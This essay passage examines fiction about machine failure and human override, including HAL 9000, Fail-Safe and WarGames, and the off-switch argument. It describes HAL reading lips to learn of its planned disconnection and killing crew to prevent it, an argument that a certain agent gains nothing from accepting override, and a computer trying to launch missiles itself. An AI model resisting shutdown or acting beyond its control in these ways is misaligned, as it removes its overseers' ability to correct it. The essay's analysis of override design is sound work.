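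Real spacecraft designers try to avoid backups that share faults with the primary system. HotHardware's *NASA Built A Computer For Artemis II That Can't Fail* describes the Orion spacecraft's four primary computer modules, which a single software bug could in theory disable together. A different team therefore wrote the software for a backup computer. NASA says it takes over if all the others fail, and that the crew can fly Orion manually at any time. Separate teams can still make the same mistake, as Butler and Finelli warned, so the headline's claim that the computer can't fail is hardly better supported than HAL's claim.

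### An override that the computer could block

Bowman and Poole go into a sealed pod so that HAL can't hear them discuss disconnecting it, but HAL reads their lips. According to *Happy Birthday, HAL* (Garfinkel, 1997), Clarke did not believe that a computer would ever read lips, and the scene is in the film only because Kubrick insisted. The plot does not need the lip-reading, because HAL controls the pods, the doors and the hibernating astronauts' life support, and could have interfered once Bowman and Poole began to act. A software agent that can read its users' messages could learn of a planned shutdown more easily than HAL did.

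HAL's certainty also makes it more likely to resist an override. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' analysis of the off switch, an agent gains from letting a person decide because it might be wrong about what is best. But if the agent is certain that an action is worth 10, it expects 10 from acting. If it lets a person decide and she errs with probability *ε*, it expects 10(1 − *ε*), which is less than 10 unless she never errs. HAL believes that it can't be wrong and that people often are, so by its own estimate it has no reason to accept an override.

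In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, Mission Control is too far away to help when HAL kills the hibernating crew members within minutes. Smithsonian Magazine's *When We Go to Mars, Will We Have a Real-Life HAL 9000* says a crew on the way to Mars could wait up to 40 minutes for a reply from Earth. At Jupiter's distance, the wait would be more than an hour.

Bowman succeeds because he can open the emergency airlock from outside and pull out HAL's memory modules by hand, both without HAL's cooperation. The USC institute jokingly praises the modular design, which lets him remove HAL's higher functions while the automatic systems keep the ship running. A designer could take this seriously, because it resembles the Simplex architecture, in which a simple controller backs up a complex one.

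The override still comes too late for four of the five astronauts. Bowman has to cross a vacuum without a helmet to reach it. The astronauts also remark that, as far as they know, nobody has ever disconnected a 9000 computer. Orion's crew, by contrast, practised flying their spacecraft by hand. As with the cutout switches on the 737 MAX, a control that works in principle may be useless by the time people need it.

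### Responsibility aboard Discovery

Dennett asks whether HAL committed murder. Anglo-American criminal law requires a culpable state of mind, such as a purpose, a belief or negligence. Dennett thinks even Deep Blue, the IBM computer that won a game against the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1996, had simple purposes and beliefs. But he thinks moral responsibility also requires the capacity to have beliefs about one's own beliefs and desires about one's own desires. Deep Blue showed little sign of this, while HAL talks of a suspicion about the mission that it can't put out of its mind.

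Dennett then considers what might excuse HAL. The conflict between its orders might have driven it to something like insanity, or its training might have been closer to brainwashing. Dennett gives most weight to duress. If HAL believed that disconnection would destroy it, it could plead self-defence. He thinks Bowman committed assault, not murder, because he only removed modules that could be put back. If HAL did not know it could be restored, its trainers might be to blame for not telling it.

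This defence of HAL depends on its having a mind, which a writer can simply give it. David Stork, who edited *HAL's Legacy*, expects that for quite some time the guilty mind in such cases will belong to a person who uses AI for bad ends. Negligence is more relevant to the failures in real accident reports. Officials gave HAL conflicting orders, and designers gave one computer control of the doors, the pods and the sleepers' life support. We can ask whether a careful designer would have done that without deciding whether HAL is conscious. Putting HAL on trial could even protect the officials and designers from blame, much as Elish argues that blaming the nearest operator does.

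### *Fail-Safe* and the laws of probability

The American political scientists Eugene Burdick and Harvey Wheeler made an explicit argument about machine failure in their 1962 novel *Fail-Safe*. In the story, American bombers fly to waiting points near the Soviet Union whenever radar shows an unidentified aircraft. During one of these alerts, a blown condenser sends a squadron a false order to attack. The president can't call the bombers back because their crews are told to ignore any spoken recall, which an enemy could imitate. They destroy Moscow, and the president has New York bombed to convince the Soviet leader that the attack was an accident.

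The rule about recalls illustrates a difficulty in designing an override. It stops an enemy from cancelling a genuine order, but it also stops the president from cancelling a false one. The crews would need a way to verify who is speaking.

Burdick and Wheeler presented more than a possibility. In their introduction, which Time quoted in a hostile review, they called the story "true" and wrote that "the laws of probability assure us that ultimately it will occur". If an accident has the same probability *p* every year, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one accident in *n* years is

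1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With an annual probability *p* of 0.1%, the cumulative probability is about 5% over 50 years and 63% over 1,000. It approaches 100% as the number of years *n* grows, however small *p* is, so the novelists are right up to this point.

But the risk may change from year to year. The table compares a constant risk with two that start at 1% and decline. One declines slowly, from 1/100 to 1/101, 1/102 and so on. The other falls by a tenth every year.

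| Period | Constant 0.1% | Starts at 1%, declines slowly | Starts at 1%, falls by a tenth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 4.9% | 33.6% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 years | 63.2% | 91.0% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 years | 99.995% | 99.0% | 9.5% |
| Forever | 100% | 100% | 9.5% |

The chance of at least one accident can't exceed the sum of the yearly chances. In the last column these are 1% + 0.9% + 0.81% and so on, which add up to 10% even over infinite time. An accident is certain in the long run only if the yearly chances add up to infinity, as they do in the other two columns. No one can determine from the laws of probability which column describes the real world.

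"Ultimately" also holds only if the bombers stay on alert forever, but governments can dismantle a system after 50 years. Burdick and Wheeler did not need certainty to make their case, because a 5% chance of losing Moscow and New York within 50 years would have been reason enough to change the system.

Nobody knew the risk of accidental war. A 1962 article in New Left Review, a British socialist journal, argued that the probability would grow geometrically with the number of weapons. It also said that the probabilities of the errors involved could not be quantified, which leaves little basis for a claim about the rate of growth. Experience since then has narrowed the range of plausible risks only slightly. By the same reasoning as for a product test, the 64 years without a nuclear war from 1962 to 2026 rule out, with 95% confidence, a constant annual risk above about 4.6%. Annual risks of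 0.1% and 4% are both compatible with that record.

### What the critics of *Fail-Safe* got right

Time objected mainly that the novel reversed the principle in its title. According to the magazine, the Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, had no machine like the one in the book. Each pilot who reached his waiting point had to turn back unless he received a spoken order to continue, so a breakdown in communications would have sent the bombers home.

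If *Time* described the procedures correctly, they rule out the blown condenser as a cause of accidental war. This does not show that accidental war was impossible, because turning back by default protects against a missing message but not a false one. Coded messages and checks at several levels of command protected against false orders, but *Time* gave no evidence of how often those safeguards might fail.

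An incident a year before the novel appeared shows how much depends on what people are supposed to do by default when communication fails. On 24 November 1961, the Strategic Air Command lost contact with the North American air defence headquarters and its warning radars. Crews rushed to their bombers because an attack might have destroyed the stations. In fact, a motor had overheated at a relay station in Colorado, through which all the supposedly independent communication lines passed. Bombers in the air were supposed to return home if they heard nothing, but commanders on the ground were supposed to prepare for war if they lost contact. Both rules were reasonable, but the second turned an equipment fault into an alert. General Thomas Power, the commander, suspected a signal failure and did not alert the president.

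Sidney Hook, a philosopher at New York University, attacked the novel in a pamphlet called *The Fail-Safe Fallacy*. The critic Robert Brustein mocked him for refuting a second-rate fantasy, and the two sides argued in the letters pages of the New York Review of Books. Kenneth Stern, another New York philosopher, defended Hook for correcting a false belief about a safety precaution, and Brustein answered that Hook could not tell imagination from reality. Hook (1964) later replied that the novel claimed to be sober truth and that he had shown its claim that accidental war was inescapable to be false.

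Hook has the better argument on this point. Burdick and Wheeler made a factual claim in their introduction, and it should be open to checking even though a novel follows it. The book also reached many readers, with Time reporting sales of 280,000 copies.

Hook was less careful about his own predictions. In a passage from the pamphlet that Brustein quoted in his New York Review reply, Hook wrote that if the novel's influence grew and the resulting hysteria led the United States to cut its defences, the communists would become "progressively emboldened" in disarmament talks. Each step in this prediction needs evidence, just as the novelists' claim did.

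The 1964 film adaptation of *Fail-Safe* ends with a notice stating the official position of the Defense Department and the Air Force that their safeguards ensure such events "cannot happen". This claim and the novelists' certainty that such events will happen are equally hard to support.

### Officers who would not turn their keys

*WarGames* (1983), directed by John Badham, opens with two officers in a missile silo who receive an order to launch. One of them refuses to turn his key without confirmation by phone. The order is a test, and 22% of crews fail it. An official then persuades the government to take the officers "out of the loop" and let a computer carry out launch orders.

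The crews cannot tell a real launch order from a false one, although the film presents their refusals as a safeguard. In the terms used for human review, their catch rate and false override rate are both 22%. If both kinds of error did equal harm, refusals would help only if more than half of all launch orders were false. If a false launch were 1,000 times as bad as a failure to retaliate, refusals would help if more than about one order in 1,000 were false.

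Refusals would also do little to prevent a war. If a false order reached 100 silos and each crew had a 22% chance of refusing, 78 crews would still launch on average. Even with only ten silos, if the crews decided independently, the chance that all of them would refuse would be 0.22¹⁰, or about one in 3.8 million. A person can stop an attack only if every order has to pass through them, as it does with the commander who issues it.

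In *WarGames*, a teenager who thinks he has found an unreleased video game breaks into the military's new computer and starts a simulation, which appears on the screens at headquarters as a Soviet attack. The general prepares to respond, but the scientist who designed the computer persuades him to wait. Staff telephone bases that the screens show as destroyed, and people answer. Like Petrov, the general has evidence from outside the system that raised the alarm. The computer then tries to launch the missiles itself, which it can do because the officials who removed the launch officers left it able to find the launch codes.

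The film had a documented effect on policy, though on a different subject, computer security. New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* (2018) reports that President Ronald Reagan watched it at Camp David on its opening weekend. A few days later he asked his military advisers whether someone could break into the government's most sensitive computers. After a week, he was told that the problem was "much worse than you think". The account comes from Fred Kaplan's history of cyber war, *Dark Territory*.

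In September 1984 Reagan signed NSDD-145, a directive that set a national policy for protecting government computers and communications and gave the National Security Agency a leading role. Lawmakers watched clips of the film while debating a law against hacking, a forerunner of today's Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. These measures addressed the teenager's break-in but not the decision to replace the officers, and the directive contains no rule about human control of launches.

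Experts already knew about the weakness when the film led a president to ask about it. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at RAND, had warned in 1967 about remote access to military computers, and according to Kaplan, the screenwriters consulted him.

### Lost skills and useful hesitation

In E. M. Forster's short story *The Machine Stops* (1909), people live underground in separate rooms and can no longer do without the global Machine that supplies their air, food, light and conversation. A Mending Apparatus repairs the Machine. When faults appear, such as strange noises in the music and foul bathwater, people complain, wait and eventually get used to them. Then the Mending Apparatus breaks down. Nobody understands the Machine as a whole, and when it stops, the people who depend on it die.

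In Forster's story, people adjust to slow deterioration, so each new fault has to be worse than the last before anyone objects. They also lose the ability to repair the system because they never have to. Users may not notice this loss while the system still works. If 5% of the people who understand a system retire each year and nobody replaces them, about half are gone after 14 years.

Evidence from real workplaces supports a weaker version of Forster's story, since the Polish endoscopists and the airline pilots lost at most part of their skill. Forster's characters are totally helpless because he assumes that everyone depends on one machine and nobody practises living without it. The exceptions are some survivors on the surface, who never depended on it.

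Stanisław Lem's 1968 story *The Inquest* makes a case for hesitation. Commander Pirx takes a ship to Saturn with a crew of humans and androids, not knowing which are which, to help decide whether androids should replace people on such voyages. The android pilot engineers an emergency near Saturn's rings, and his plan depends on how Pirx will react. Pirx can't decide what to do and gives no order. The plan fails because the android had not allowed for this. A court later examines whether Pirx was at fault for his silence.

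Lem shows that hesitation can defeat an opponent who has predicted a decisive response, which is narrower than a general defence of human indecision. Hesitation can also help when the situation is stable and a wrong action is irreversible. The *Vincennes* would not have destroyed an airliner if its captain had waited, and the pilots of Air France 447 would have been safer holding their course. On Volvo's test track, however, drivers who waited to see what the car would do hit the obstacle. Pirx stayed silent without recognising which kind of situation he was in, so the story shows that hesitation can be lucky but gives no rule for when to hesitate.

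### Fiction as evidence

In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, objects to treating stories as data. Authors invent events to make a good story, so those events are not a sample of what happens in reality. People who would never cite *The Terminator* as proof may still begin a discussion of AI by asking whether the film's events will happen, and the film then determines which possibilities they consider. Even a thousand films about rebellious computers would not be evidence that a rebellion is more likely, because the writers were all choosing what audiences like.

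A story becomes more convincing as its author fills in causes and motives, but each added event can only make the whole sequence less probable. If each of six steps in a plot had an even chance of following from the one before, all six would happen less than 2% of the time. In *Extensional versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about a break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. One group gave a higher probability to a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in relations than another group gave to a break for any reason, even though a break for any reason includes one that follows an invasion.

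It is harder to establish whether stories about AI change public attitudes. In "Scary Robots" (2019), Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal surveyed 1,078 people in the United Kingdom about eight common hopes and fears for AI, which Cave and Dihal had identified in fiction and non-fiction. Only two of the eight produced more excitement than concern. A quarter of the respondents thought AI meant robots. These results are consistent with films shaping expectations, but people who worry about machines may also prefer films about dangerous machines.

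Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter came closer to testing whether fiction changes opinions in *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?* (2018). Americans who had seen more films about frightening armed machines were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and the link was stronger when the researchers asked about films first. Asking about films first made little difference to the views of respondents overall. Fiction may therefore supply arguments and images to people who already know it well, without changing other people's views.

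Defenders of fiction reply that they do not use it as a sample. The philosopher Catherine Elgin argues in *Fiction as Thought Experiment* (2014) that a story can work like a thought experiment in physics or ethics. It sets aside distracting circumstances to make some feature of a situation easier to see, as a laboratory experiment does by isolating one factor. Meehl's broken leg example shows that a formula can omit a decisive fact, even though he invented the professor, because one conceivable case is enough to show this.

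Unlike a laboratory researcher, who arranges the conditions but does not choose the result, a novelist chooses both. Lem could have had Pirx's silence kill everyone in the same emergency. A story can still show that something is conceivable, or that a plan depends on an unstated condition, such as a stop control that the machine can't reach. But someone has to examine a real system to find out whether it meets that condition, and test people to find out how often they would use the control in time. Reagan sought this kind of check after seeing *WarGames*, when he asked his advisers whether it could happen and waited a week for them to find out.
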